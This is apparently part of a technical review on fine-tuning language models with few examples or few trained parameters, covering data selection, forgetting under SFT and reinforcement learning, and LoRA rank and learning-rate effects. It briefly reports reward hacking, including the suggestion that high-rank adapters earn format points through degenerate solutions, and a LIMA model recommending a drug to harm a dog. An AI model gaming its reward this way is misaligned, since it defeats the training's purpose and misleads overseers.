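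Li and colleagues first tested this on GSM8K with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which scored 55.7% before training and 77.0% after training on the full set.

| Problems used | Random choice | LearnAlign |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 73.1 | 74.8 |
| 500 | 75.1 | 76.4 |
| 1,000 | 75.6 | 77.5 |
| 2,000 | 75.5 | 78.3 |

Training on 100 problems chosen at random gave 82% of the gain from the full set, and careful selection raised that to 90%. With 1,000 problems, LearnAlign beat training on the full set by half a point, or about seven of the 1,319 test problems, which is too small a difference to show that less data is better.

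The choice of training problems mattered more on a harder and more varied collection of 17,000 problems. The base model Qwen2.5-3B averaged 19.7% on four mathematics benchmarks and one programming benchmark. Its average rose to 44.9% after training on all the problems, 34.8% after training on 1,000 random ones, and 42.4% after training on 1,000 chosen by LearnAlign. Qwen2.5-7B started at 30.7% and reached 58.9% with all the problems, 48.1% with 1,000 random ones, and 54.6% with 1,000 chosen by LearnAlign. Methods designed to choose data for supervised fine-tuning did not consistently beat random choice.

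Some of the shortfall came from stopping training early. The 3B model was trained for 250 steps when it used the selected problems, compared with 2,174 when it used the full set. After 2,000 steps on the selected problems, it matched or beat the full-set model on all three mathematics tests that Li and colleagues compared. As in the one-problem runs, sampling more answers made up for having fewer problems.

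Selecting problems with LearnAlign took 8.9 hours on one graphics processor and the short training run took 2.4, compared with 42.3 hours for training on the full set. An earlier method, LIMR, needs that full 42.3-hour run before it can select any problems. But random selection takes no time, so a fairer comparison would be between LearnAlign and a model trained on 1,000 random problems for an extra 8.9 hours.

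### Choosing what to learn from preference pairs

In DPO, the equivalent of an uninformative prompt is a pair that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin. DPO scales its update for each pair by σ(−m), where m is the amount by which the implied reward favours the preferred answer. This weight is 0.50 when the model is undecided (m = 0), 0.05 at m = 3 and 0.95 at m = −3. DPO therefore gives easy pairs little weight automatically, but some of the pairs with the most weight will be labelling mistakes. Selecting pairs only by how strongly the model favours the rejected answer would raise the share of mislabelled pairs in the training data.

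Tokens can also be selected within a pair. *ConfPO* (Yoon, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) builds on SimPO, a variant of DPO that drops the reference model and averages over an answer's tokens. The researchers found that a small share of the tokens produces most of the gradient, usually ones to which the model gave low probability. ConfPO therefore trains only on tokens whose probability is below the average for their answer. For example, when a rejected answer sorts some numbers incorrectly and ends with the wrong one, the tokens it keeps include that final number.

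ConfPO did better than training on every token across several models on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, two benchmarks of how well a model answers people's requests. It needed no extra computation. Yoon and colleagues also report less reward hacking for a given KL divergence from the starting model. The method makes better use of each comparison, but people still have to collect the same number of comparisons.

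### What curation costs and what a small set omits

Building a small dataset can take a great deal of work. Ye and colleagues began with tens of millions of problems and discarded those that a seven-billion-weight model could solve in a few attempts. Even one attempt at each would mean over ten million answers, more than the 5.3 million sampled to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero. They then ran stronger models on the remaining problems and reviewed solutions by hand. Wang and colleagues ranked their 1,209 problems by training on all of them for 500 steps, which took about half a million answers, although many of the lower-ranked problems later worked nearly as well as the top-ranked ones. Zhou and colleagues say that constructing LIMA's examples took significant effort and would be hard to scale up. Such work is easier to justify if the dataset can be reused for many models. Hand-written answers can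 be used to train any model, but problems chosen for their success rate suit only models of similar ability.

A small training set also has gaps. LIMA's training data contained no conversations longer than one turn, and in six of ten test conversations the model stopped following instructions within three exchanges. Because the researchers had tested for this problem, they knew to add 30 example conversations, which raised the share of excellent replies from 45% to 76%.

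LIMA's training data also covered safety thinly, with only 13 examples of refusing a harmful request. On 30 sensitive test prompts, the model responded safely 80% of the time, but it did so on only six of the ten with malicious intent, and it did worst when that intent was implicit. When one user wanted to slip something into the food of a neighbour's dog, the model recommended a drug and explained how to give it. A dataset of one mathematics problem has no examples of refusal, and its reward would not change if the model stopped refusing harmful requests.

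## Does changing fewer weights mean less drift elsewhere?

An adapter can change a model's abilities even when nearly all of the model's weights are frozen. The frozen weights work together with the adapter's weights, and a change anywhere in the calculation can affect the result. Removing the adapter restores the original model exactly.

Training a single number can change every answer a model gives. A language model's last step turns a score for each token into a probability, and one could add a trainable number that multiplies all the scores. At 1 it has no effect. At 2, a choice between two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 becomes a choice between 0.988 and 0.012. At 0 every token is equally likely and the model writes nonsense, even though its original weights are unchanged. TinyLoRA's 13 numbers are similar because they act on 196 matrices at once. Conversely, if part of a network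 responds only to Hungarian text, training could rewrite thousands of weights there without changing any answer in English.

Most of the evidence on drift comes from comparing training methods that can change every weight. This evidence shows what training fewer parameters would have to limit to reduce drift.

### Comparing methods at the same new-task score

Shenfeld and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on mathematics problems, chemistry questions and software tool use. They also trained OpenVLA, a robot-control model with seven billion weights, to pick up a can in simulation. SFT and reinforcement learning used the same prompts. For the language model, reinforcement learning used GRPO with a right-or-wrong reward and no KL penalty. The SFT solutions came from DeepSeek-R1 in mathematics and GPT-4o in chemistry, and the team kept only the correct ones.

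Six benchmarks measured the language model's old abilities: HellaSwag and WinoGrande for common sense, TruthfulQA for resisting popular misconceptions, MMLU for general knowledge, IFEval for following instructions and HumanEval for programming. The robot's old task was opening and closing drawers.

Training a model longer or more aggressively usually makes it learn more and forget more, so comparing one run of each method could be misleading. The team trained dozens of models with different settings and plotted each one's old-task score against its new-task score. The upper edge of these points, called the Pareto frontier, shows the best old-task score achieved at each new-task score.

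Reinforcement learning improved performance on the new task while scores on old tasks hardly moved, whereas supervised fine-tuning (SFT) lowered the old scores. The loss under SFT was steepest in mathematics, where even a small gain on the new task came with a sharp drop elsewhere. In chemistry and tool use, the model kept some of its old performance until it approached high accuracy on the new task. Larger models did not fare better, as SFT showed the same trade-off in chemistry with 3, 7 and 14 billion weights.

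### What predicts forgetting?

Finding the cause required hundreds of runs, so Shenfeld and colleagues built a much smaller task called ParityMNIST. They first trained a three-layer network to classify handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. On the digits, it only had to get the parity right, so any even digit counted as correct for a picture of a 4. They then fine-tuned the network on the digits alone and measured forgetting as the loss of accuracy on clothing.

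Many policies solve this task equally well, and the same is true of most tasks for language models. Suppose that when the starting network is shown a 4, it gives each even digit a probability of 0.16 and each odd digit 0.04, so it is right 80% of the time. One trained policy gives each even digit 0.198 and each odd digit 0.002. Another gives 0.98 to the digit 0, 0.0025 to each of the other even digits and 0.002 to each odd digit. Both are right 99% of the time, but the forward KL from the starting network is 0.43 nats for the policy that keeps all the even digits likely and 2.97 nats for the one that puts nearly all its probability on 0.

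SFT with arbitrary labels, such as the experiment's 0 for every even digit and 1 for every odd digit, pushes the network towards the distant kind of solution. A reward for correct parity doesn't do this, because it treats all even digits alike.

When the team plotted forgetting against forward KL on the digits, the runs from every method fell on a single curve. The table gives the R² of a quadratic fit for this and other measures of change. R² is the share of the variation in forgetting that the fitted curve explains.

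| Measure of change in the toy task | R² |
|---|---|
| Forward KL on the new task | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL on the new task | 0.93 |
| Total variation distance between the policies | 0.80 |
| Weight change, weighted by importance to the old task | 0.58 |
| Weight change, largest strength of the update | 0.58 |
| Change in internal activations | 0.52 to 0.55 |
| Sum of absolute weight changes | 0.34 |

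Forward KL predicted much more than the weighted measure of weight change, even though only the weighted measure used information about the old task. In the language models, forward KL accounted for 71% of the variation. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the weaker fit in these models to noise in their estimates of KL and accuracy.

The table omits the number of changed weights and the rank of the update because the unrestricted runs differed too little in either once rounding no longer hid small changes. The experiment is therefore evidence against weight distance as a predictor, but it did not test deliberately limiting which weights may change.

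The strong correlation didn't prove that KL was the cause, so the team tried to control KL directly. For each digit, they calculated the label distribution that gave perfect parity accuracy while staying as close as possible to the starting network, and drew SFT labels from it. The network trained on these labels forgot less than the one trained by reinforcement learning. In another test, SFT on the outputs of a network already trained by reinforcement learning matched that network's trade-off. How much a model forgets through imitation therefore depends on how far the examples are from what it would have done itself.

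### Why the model's own answers help

GRPO differs from SFT in two ways that might explain its smaller shifts in KL. It trains on the model's own current answers, and it lowers the probability of bad answers as well as raising the probability of good ones. Shenfeld and colleagues ran four methods on the chemistry task to separate the effects of these two differences.

| Source of the answers | Raises good answers only | Also lowers bad answers |
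|---|---|---|
| The model as it trains | 1–0 Reinforce | GRPO |
| Fixed in advance | SFT | SimPO |

1–0 Reinforce samples answers from the model and trains it to imitate the correct ones. It behaved like GRPO, with little forgetting and a small KL divergence. SimPO, which here learned from correct and incorrect answers generated by other models, behaved like SFT. The difference came from the source of the answers, not from lowering the probability of incorrect ones.

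The team's theorem describes the same process mathematically. Let S be the set of correct answers, and π(S) the probability that the model gives one of them. Discarding the wrong answers and rescaling the rest gives a new distribution q, with q(y) = π(y) / π(S) for every correct answer. Of all the distributions that are always right, q is the closest to π, at a distance of

KL(q ‖ π) = −log π(S).

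Each policy gradient step starts from the model the previous step produced and moves it towards q. Under certain conditions, the sequence ends at the always-correct policy that minimises KL(π ‖ π₀) among those the model can represent.

The theorem requires a right-or-wrong reward and a finite set of answers. The available policies must form an exponential family, a type of distribution with convenient geometry, and must include one that is always right. Each step must also reach its target exactly or with errors that add up to a finite total. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks do not generally form such a family. Their proof also assumes that every policy gives every answer some probability. An always-correct policy can't do this if wrong answers exist, so the result makes sense only as a limit that training approaches. The theorem also concerns reverse KL, whereas forward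 KL was the best predictor of forgetting. It plausibly explains the pattern in the experiments, but it doesn't guarantee the same pattern in a large model.

The formula still shows that a model must move further to master a skill it starts out worse at. A model that is right 80% of the time has to move at least 0.22 nats to be always right. At 50% the minimum is 0.69 nats, and at 1% it is 4.6. Training on its own answers can keep a model's movement close to this minimum, but for an unfamiliar skill the minimum is large whatever the method.

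### How fresh do the answers have to be?

*Retaining by Doing* reached a similar conclusion with more models and a different set of tasks. It trained Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion weights on instruction following (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) or Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle. It then measured the average drop in performance on the tasks each model had not been trained on, which also included competition mathematics and two safety tests. The answers used for SFT came from a Llama model with 70 billion weights. REINFORCE, the classic policy gradient method, uses the raw reward where GRPO uses an advantage.

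Each cell gives the gain on the trained task, then the drop on the other tasks, in percentage points. A negative drop means the other tasks improved.

| Model and method | Instructions | Knowledge | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, SFT | 25.2 / 27.8 | 11.1 / 38.5 | 25.5 / 36.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, REINFORCE | 17.8 / 7.7 | 8.6 / −0.1 | 7.5 / −0.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GRPO | 18.4 / 3.4 | 14.6 / −0.2 | 60.4 / −0.5 |
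| Qwen2.5 7B, SFT | 24.2 / 5.6 | 9.4 / 14.6 | 10.4 / 29.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, REINFORCE | 5.7 / 2.9 | 6.4 / −0.6 | 11.9 / −0.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, GRPO | 17.0 / 0.2 | 8.4 / 0.2 | 29.2 / −0.3 |

Models trained with REINFORCE usually learned less than those trained with GRPO but forgot similarly little, so GRPO's way of calculating advantages doesn't explain the retention. The KL penalty doesn't explain it either, since removing it left the trade-off between learning and forgetting much the same, except when the team trained Llama models to follow instructions.

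The answers also had to be recent. A model trained to imitate correct answers it had written before training began still forgot a great deal. As training changes the model, its old answers stop being typical of what it would write. Having the model write new answers at the start of each pass through the data was enough to make forgetting mild or remove it, and took less computation than sampling at every step.

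Forward KL predicted losses elsewhere less well here than in Shenfeld and colleagues' experiments, and the individual runs make the correlation of 0.52 unsurprising. With Qwen2.5-1.5B, GRPO on arithmetic reached a KL of 34.9 and lost 0.9 points elsewhere. When the same model was trained to imitate its own earlier answers on the knowledge task, the KL was only 3.0, but the model lost 14.0 points. KL values from different tasks are evidently not on a common scale. Within each task, GRPO always had the smallest KL and the smallest drop, but the two kinds of SFT did not always rank in the expected order.

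*Retaining by Doing* also explains why the result is surprising. SFT and reinforcement learning both bring the model closer to an ideal policy for the new task, but they measure the remaining distance differently. As Lambert explains, SFT samples from the ideal policy, while reinforcement learning samples from the model. SFT therefore penalises the model for missing anything the ideal policy does, which ought to make the model spread its probability widely and keep old behaviour. Reinforcement learning can let the model concentrate on one type of good answer and drop the rest.

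A simulation showed when this intuition fails. The researchers represented a policy as a single bell curve covering an old skill and trained it to cover a new one. Reinforcement learning lost slightly more of the overlap with the old skill than imitation did (0.70 against 0.64). They then gave the policy two bell curves, which is closer to a language model with many skills. Reinforcement learning moved one curve to the new target and left the other largely in place, while imitation lost 0.12 of the old overlap. Reinforcement learning also began to lose the old overlap as the new target moved further away.

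### A rival explanation

In *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025) studied a harder case, where one model learns seven tasks in sequence. They trained all the weights of a seven-billion-weight Qwen model that answers questions about images. By the end, task scores had fallen from their best by an average of 10.4 points with SFT and 2.3 points with GRPO. On MMLU-Pro, SFT lowered the score from 47.5% to 30.6%, while GRPO raised it to 48.3%.

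Their explanation is that GRPO doesn't update the model when all the answers in a group get the same reward, as happens when the model has already mastered a question or has no chance of answering it. SFT still trains the model towards the reference answer in both cases.

The other experiments support only part of this. REINFORCE still updates the model when all the answers are right, because each has a reward of 1, yet it caused little forgetting in *Retaining by Doing*. Imitating fresh correct answers also updates the model on questions it has mastered. Like GRPO, these methods don't train the model on answers it would never have given. Lai and colleagues also tried removing the questions that the model never answered correctly at the start of a task. If those questions had no effect on training, removing them should not have affected retention, but the average loss grew from 2.3 to 4.5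 points. Some of them may have become solvable later in training.

The size of the gap between SFT and GRPO is also uncertain, because the SFT runs used ten times the learning rate. Training on the model's own answers didn't always preserve its other abilities. With ReMax, a related method that also trains on them, the MMLU-Pro score fell from 47.5% to 35.4% when the model reasoned step by step but rose from 40.0% to 41.0% when it answered directly. The model seems to have kept its knowledge but become worse at step-by-step reasoning on this test.

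### What a limit on parameters might add

The theorem gives a reason to doubt that freezing weights reduces drift by itself. Freezing weights shrinks the set of policies the model can reach, so the nearest good policy it can reach may be further from the starting model and can't be closer. If training always found the nearest good policy, freezing weights could never reduce drift. It can help only because real training goes further than necessary or stops before it has fully learned the task.

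The best-known evidence that changing fewer weights reduces drift elsewhere comes from Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*. They trained Llama 2 7B on programming and mathematics by imitation, using either question-and-answer examples or up to 20 billion tokens of ordinary text. They compared full fine-tuning with LoRA at ranks 16, 64 and 256, after searching for a good learning rate for each method. They measured what the model forgot with HellaSwag, WinoGrande and a set of school science questions.

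After training on 20 billion tokens of code, the fully fine-tuned model averaged 54.5% on the old tasks, and the rank-256 LoRA model averaged 61.7%. But the LoRA model had learned less. It solved 22.4% of HumanEval's programming problems, compared with 26.3% for the fully fine-tuned model. Biderman and colleagues point out that a model that changes less will trivially forget less. The informative comparison is between models that have learned the same amount.

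The comparison came out differently in programming and mathematics. With question-and-answer examples in programming, rank 256 matched full fine-tuning (49.8% and 49.7% on HumanEval) and forgot less. In mathematics, full fine-tuning had the better trade-off. After 16 passes through the examples, scores on the old tasks had fallen to nearly the same level, 56.7% for rank 256 and 55.9% for full fine-tuning. Models trained at higher ranks generally learned more and forgot more, so the rank partly controlled how far training went.

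### The new directions that LoRA adds

Two models with equal scores can also differ internally. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) examined the Llama 2 models from that study and RoBERTa, a smaller language model they had trained on six classification tasks. They used SVD to compare the strongest directions in each weight matrix before and after training.

Full fine-tuning mostly made small adjustments to existing directions, while LoRA often added strong new ones, called intruder dimensions. A direction counts as an intruder if its similarity to every original direction is below a chosen threshold. Suppose a matrix's two strongest directions have strengths of 10 and 4, and LoRA adds one with a strength of 6 at right angles to both. The new direction becomes the second strongest in the matrix, and it affects every input that has a component along it.

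The team tested whether these directions cause forgetting by weakening the strongest intruder in each matrix after training. In a rank-256 model trained on mathematics, reducing it to 30% of its strength removed a third of the forgetting and lowered accuracy on the trained task by only 0.1%. Weakening original directions of similar strength increased forgetting. This is good evidence that the intruders cause some of the forgetting and that performance on the new task requires little of their strength.

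LoRA still usually forgot less than full fine-tuning, even when the RoBERTa models had equal accuracy on the trained task. But at high learning rates it gained more intruder dimensions and forgot more than full fine-tuning. Shuttleworth and colleagues also trained RoBERTa on six tasks in turn, merging each adapter into the weights before training the next. LoRA then lost earlier skills faster than full fine-tuning at every rank, and the lowest ranks, which train the fewest parameters, lost them fastest. The researchers recommend keeping a separate adapter for each task instead of merging them.

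Other LoRA studies also suggest that the number of parameters matters less than what they change. *Least but not Last* (2026) attached adapters to different groups of directions in the same matrices and found very different amounts of forgetting at similar accuracy. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) found substantial forgetting with ordinary LoRA, but penalizing changes likely to harm old skills recovered about four percentage points with the same number of parameters. *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting In LoRA via Mean-Field Attention Dynamics* (Koubbi, Hernandez and Boussard, 2024) used a simplified mathematical model and found signs of an abrupt transition from remembering to forgetting as the update grew larger or the network deeper.

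### The same number of changed weights, different forgetting

All of these LoRA results come from training without a reward. Lu and colleagues measured drift while training three Llama models on school mathematics with GRPO and no KL penalty. They used the same six old-task benchmarks as Shenfeld and colleagues.

| Method | Forward KL on the new task | Loss on old tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 1.0 (1B model), 1.5 (8B model) | 1.3 to 3.1 points |
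| LoRA and random masks | 0.4 to 1.3 | up to 5.4 points |
| Deletion Tuning | at most 0.05 | less than about 1 point |

Comparing the sparse methods is the most direct test of whether the number of changed weights matters. The sparser of the two random masks trained 0.05% of the weights, and Deletion Tuning, which can only set weights to zero, deleted 0.035% to 0.046%. The counts are close, but only Deletion Tuning kept the model near its starting behaviour.

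Part of Deletion Tuning's advantage in the smallest model may come from having learned less than full fine-tuning. That can't explain the 8B result, where the two methods scored nearly the same on the new task. Lu and colleagues suggest that deletion keeps each edit small because a weight can only move as far as zero. The sparser random mask used a learning rate a thousand times that of full fine-tuning, so its few weights could move a long way. Deletion Tuning's weights were also selected during training, while the random mask was fixed beforehand. The experiment does not separate the effect of choosing the weights from the effect of only being able to delete them.

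These runs also qualify the two earlier findings. Full fine-tuning with GRPO lost up to 3.1 points, so training on the model's own answers reduces forgetting but doesn't always prevent it. The method with a very low KL forgot least, but among the other methods a higher KL didn't always mean more forgetting. The largest loss, 5.4 points, occurred with a KL of no more than about 1.3, while full fine-tuning reached a KL of 1.5 and lost at most 3.1 points.

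### Rank, learning rate and divergence

In a 2026 workshop paper, *Connecting Low-Rank Adapters and Policy Stability in GRPO Fine-Tuning*, Rottman, Tonin and colleagues found a more regular effect of rank. They trained Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with one to three billion weights on GSM8K, using LoRA at six ranks from 4 to 128. In all three families, the KL divergence from the starting model rose with rank. Models trained at ranks of 64 and above drifted about ten times as far as those trained at ranks of 16 and below, with little difference in accuracy.

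They also found that, on the Gemma model, rank 16 stayed about ten times closer to the starting model than full fine-tuning did, with or without a KL penalty. The penalty made only a modest difference to this distance. Removing it caused the reward to fall to zero under full fine-tuning but barely changed the reward at rank 16.

To explain this, they derived an upper limit for a network with a single layer:

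KL ≤ μ · e^μ.

Here μ grows with the square root of the rank and with the size of the changes to LoRA's two matrices, A and B. If those changes stay the same size, quadrupling the rank doubles μ. The derivation assumes that both matrices start with random values, whereas B normally starts at zero. It also gives only an upper limit, so a real model may move less. Rottman and colleagues present the derivation as intuition and describe their experiments, which ran for 300 steps with one random seed, as preliminary.

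Their result seems to conflict with Lu and colleagues' runs, where LoRA at ranks 1 and 4 drifted nearly as far as full fine-tuning. Different learning rates are a likely reason. The workshop experiments used 0.000005 for every rank and for full fine-tuning. Lu and colleagues used 0.0001 for LoRA, twenty times the workshop rate, and 0.000001 for full fine-tuning. LoRA normally needs a higher rate than full fine-tuning, so using the same rate for both makes LoRA appear to drift less than it does in normal use. The formula supports this explanation, because even a low-rank update gives a large μ if its entries are large.

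The findings are consistent with each other if limiting the number of trainable parameters can reduce forgetting only indirectly, by keeping the model's behaviour close to the original. Low ranks did this at a fixed learning rate, and deletions did it in the Llama runs. The limit fails when the remaining parameters move far enough to make up for the frozen ones. Training on fresh answers from the model, lowering the learning rate and stopping earlier are more direct ways to limit drift. None of the experiments systematically combined these methods with different numbers of trainable parameters, so it is still unclear how much a parameter limit adds to them.

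### Measuring drift in practice

Since the number of trained parameters is an unreliable guide, drift has to be measured on the finished model. Forward KL is easy to estimate. The engineer lets the starting model answer a set of prompts, calculates the probability of each answer under both models, and averages

log π₀(y | x) − log π(y | x).

If the starting model gives a 200-token answer a log-probability of −60 and the trained model gives it −66, that answer contributes 6 nats, or 0.03 nats per token. A single answer can contribute a negative value, so the average needs many answers. Dividing by length makes long and short answers easier to compare, although changes at a few important tokens can still have little effect on the average.

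The prompts should include problems from the new task that were not in the training set, because Shenfeld and colleagues found the link with forgetting on such problems. This figure is most useful for comparing runs on the same task. Separate sets of prompts for conversation, programming, other languages and [requests the model should refuse](#) show where the model's behaviour has changed.

KL shows that behaviour has changed but not whether it has become worse, so benchmarks of old abilities are also needed. Scores on small benchmarks are noisy. HumanEval has 164 problems, and for a model that solves half of them the standard error is about 3.9 points, more than most of the losses in the Llama runs. Comparing the two models problem by problem shows changes that the totals hide. If 12 problems go from right to wrong and 8 from wrong to right, the score falls by only four problems, although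 20 results have changed. Averages across benchmarks can also hide losses, since a ten-point drop on one of six tests leaves the average unchanged if the other five each rise by two points.

A lower score can also reflect a change of format. In *Retaining by Doing*, Llama 3.1 8B's win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, a test of conversational answers, fell from 41.6% to 0.0% after SFT on the arithmetic puzzle, but was 42.0% after reinforcement learning. The fall to zero suggests that the model had begun to answer everything in the style of the puzzle. That is a serious fault in a chat model, but it doesn't prove that the model had lost its knowledge. Testing with more than one style of prompt helps to distinguish a change of format from a loss of knowledge, as the ReMax scores on MMLU-Pro illustrate. Shenfeld and colleagues also compared their models' internal representations of unrelated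 Wikipedia paragraphs. On a scale where 1 means the same pattern of similarities between paragraphs, the model trained by reinforcement learning scored 0.94 against the original and the SFT model scored 0.56, so the SFT model had changed in more than its format.

Any comparison between methods should use several learning rates and compare models that perform equally well on the new task, or the method that learned least will appear safest. It should also include checkpoints saved during training, because in Shuttleworth and colleagues' RoBERTa runs, forgetting kept growing after accuracy on the new task had stopped improving. An earlier checkpoint would have kept more of the old abilities without losing accuracy on the new task.

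## What is given up compared with full fine-tuning?

In reinforcement learning, LoRA usually gives up little or no accuracy on the trained task if each method gets its own learning rate. More restrictive updates can score several points below full fine-tuning, especially on small models. Small updates save most of the training memory but much less of the training time, because the model takes as long to write its answers. Several methods published in 2026 train every weight with far less memory than before, which weakens the main practical argument for small updates.

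### When capacity runs out

An adapter can store only a limited amount of information. A rank-16 LoRA adapter for a seven-billion-weight model has about 40 million parameters, so at two bits each it can store about 80 million bits. A supervised dataset with one bit of new information per token would fill it after 80 million tokens. LIMA's 750,000 tokens would fit easily. The 20 billion tokens of code that Biderman and colleagues used would not fit even at rank 256, where the adapter holds about 1.3 billion bits, and their LoRA model ended up behind the fully fine-tuned one. Thinking Machines Lab found that when a dataset is too large for the adapter, the loss keeps falling, but the model gains less from each training step.

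Rewards fill an adapter much more slowly. At one bit per answer, filling 80 million bits would take 80 million sampled answers, about fifteen times as many as DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training used. Rewards are also a poor way to teach new facts, as Tan and colleagues showed with random codes. Training every weight would not help a model that almost never guesses the right answer.

Teaching new facts therefore calls for supervised training, where capacity does matter. Switching to another kind of adapter does not reliably increase it. *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* (2026) replaced LoRA with two variants, DoRA and PiSSA, and found no consistent gain. On one test, PiSSA improved the results for Llama but was the worst of the three for Qwen.

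The table collects cases where a small update scored well below full fine-tuning. The figures are percentages.

| Small update | Model and task | Small update | All weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLoRA, 392 parameters (Morris and colleagues) | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, six mathematics tests | 52.8 | 59.5 |
| Deletion Tuning (Lu and colleagues) | Llama 3.2 1B, school mathematics | 54.4 | 60.5 |
| Deletion Tuning, supervised (Lu and colleagues) | Llama 3.2 1B, hard reasoning (BBEH) | 5.7 | 8.4 |
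| LoRA, rank 8 (Kazakov and Javat) | Qwen3-8B, logic puzzles | 11.8 | 19.1 |
| LoRA (Sidahmed and colleagues) | smallest model, win rate of summaries | 31.7 | 48.4 |

With only 392 parameters, TinyLoRA may well have been too small for a model with so much room to improve. The size of the update explains less in some other rows. On the same 1B Llama model and mathematics problems, rank-4 LoRA scored 60.6% and a random mask of 1% of the weights scored 60.7%, both level with full fine-tuning. Deletion Tuning was probably limited because it can only set weights to zero, which gives a small model fewer ways to change. On the logic puzzles, an adapter called QuanTA scored 20.6%, slightly above full fine-tuning, with about 35 million trained parameters. QuanTA builds its update from a chain of small tensors, so few parameters can produce a high-rank change. The puzzle comparison used a single random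 seed and did not tune each method separately, so LoRA's lower score there may be partly due to its settings.

### Learning rate and batch size

LoRA's best learning rate is about ten times that of full fine-tuning. The factor comes from experiments, but LoRA's construction accounts for part of it. B starts at zero, so the first training step changes only B, and the weight matrix changes by

ΔW = (α / r) · ΔB · A.

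The entries of A are small, typically around 0.01 for a matrix with 4,096 columns. At rank 1 with α = 32, moving an entry of B by 0.000001 changes the corresponding entries of W by about 32 × 0.01 × 0.000001, or 0.0000003. Full fine-tuning with Adam at the same learning rate would move them by about 0.000001. At higher ranks, the product sums more terms, and dividing by r turns the sum into an average. Thinking Machines Lab uses this averaging to explain why the best learning rate hardly depends on the rank.

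Lu and colleagues used an even wider gap, with a learning rate for LoRA 100 to 200 times that for full fine-tuning. They also tried other learning rates and KL penalties for full fine-tuning on their 7B and 8B models, but it still did no better than the small updates.

In some of Thinking Machines Lab's supervised runs, increasing the batch size raised LoRA's loss more than that of full fine-tuning, and a higher rank did not help. The team attributes this to training a product of two matrices, B and A, instead of the weights themselves. The gradient for A is proportional to B, so A cannot start learning until B has moved away from zero. After that, the best change to each matrix still depends on the other. For a fixed amount of data, a larger batch means fewer steps in which the two matrices can adjust to each other, which may explain why LoRA's loss rises more.

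### Why high ranks can collapse

In Kazakov and Javat's runs, accuracy fell sharply above rank 64. This fall, which they call rank collapse, depends on batch size as well as rank. The table shows percent accuracy on the hardest DeepMath problems. Every run made one pass through the same 5,399 problems, so larger batches meant fewer steps.

| Adapter | Batch of 64 (674 steps) | Batch of 128 (337 steps) | Batch of 256 (168 steps) |
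|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 8 | 78.1 | 64.0 | 20.3 |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 73.1 | 8.7 | 6.0 |
| LoRA, rank 256 | 2.3 | 3.2 | 3.5 |
| DoRA, rank 16 | 84.0 | 67.6 | 22.5 |
| QuanTA | 84.0 | 72.2 | 65.8 |

The step counts imply that a batch of 64 means 64 answers, eight for each of eight problems. That is small for this kind of training; DeepSeek-R1 used 512 answers per step. With the larger batches, rank 8 was still improving when training stopped, but rank 64 never started to learn. Sampling 16 answers per problem instead of eight raised rank 256's score only to 6.6%. The batch-size test did not include full fine-tuning, so the table does not show whether it would have done better than LoRA.

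The abstract of the ICML 2026 version proposes that when the reward depends only on whether an answer is right, a high-rank adapter has enough freedom to earn it with degenerate solutions that bypass coherent reasoning. The reward in these runs gave one point for a correct answer and up to 0.75 for format, split equally between closing the reasoning section properly and writing something after it. A model could therefore collect the format points without solving anything. But the collapsed runs at the largest batch size had almost no correct answers from beginning to end, which would also happen if the updates were simply too disruptive for the model to learn.

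The main evidence for the mechanism was that collapsed adapters concentrated their changes in few directions. Kazakov and Javat measured this with the effective rank,

effective rank = e^H, where H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ,

and pᵢ is direction i's share of the sum of the squared strengths. Two directions of equal strength give an effective rank of 2. If their strengths are 3 and 1, the shares are 0.9 and 0.1, and the effective rank is 1.4. At a batch size of 64, the rank-256 adapter used only 18.0 effective directions, but the rank-64 adapter used 13.8 and worked, and the rank-8 adapter did better still with 4.7. Few effective directions therefore can't be the cause of collapse. The November 2026 version of the paper accepts this and treats effective rank as a diagnostic only.

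The training recipe may have been close to unstable. With a constant learning rate, every method collapsed at this batch size, so the researchers used a rate that rose briefly and then declined. They kept it the same for all ranks and acknowledge that tuning it for each rank could move the point of collapse. Even full fine-tuning varied a lot between random seeds, scoring 77.3%, 77.7% and 64.5%.

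High ranks can also help. Khan and colleagues compared ranks 8, 64 and 256 on small models. DeepScaleR-1.5B, which had already undergone extensive reinforcement learning, learned fastest at rank 256 and rose from 28.9% to 40.0% on the 2024 AIME. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got worse at rank 256 and changed little at rank 8. The runs lasted only a few hundred steps, so a higher rank may have helped mainly by letting the model change faster. Since rank 1 matched full fine-tuning in Thinking Machines Lab's longer runs, it makes sense to start with a low rank and raise it only if training is too slow.

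### Twelve small updates under one recipe

Yin, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared twelve parameter-efficient methods with full fine-tuning in *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR*. They started from a 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model that had already learned to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, and trained it for 1,024 steps on about 17,400 mathematics problems. The table gives the average score, in percent, on six mathematics tests for some of the methods.

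| Method | What it trains | Average |
|---|---|---|
| None | nothing | 40.5 |
| Full fine-tuning | all weights | 44.9 |
| LoRA | two thin matrices, rank 32 | 42.5 |
| LoRA+ | the same, with a higher learning rate for B | 43.9 |
| DoRA | the size and direction of each column separately | 46.6 |
| LayerNorm tuning | only the normalisation weights | 41.8 |
| VeRA | scaling factors around frozen random matrices | 40.7 |
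| MiLoRA | LoRA started from the weakest directions | 18.0 |
| PiSSA | LoRA started from the strongest directions | 0.2 |

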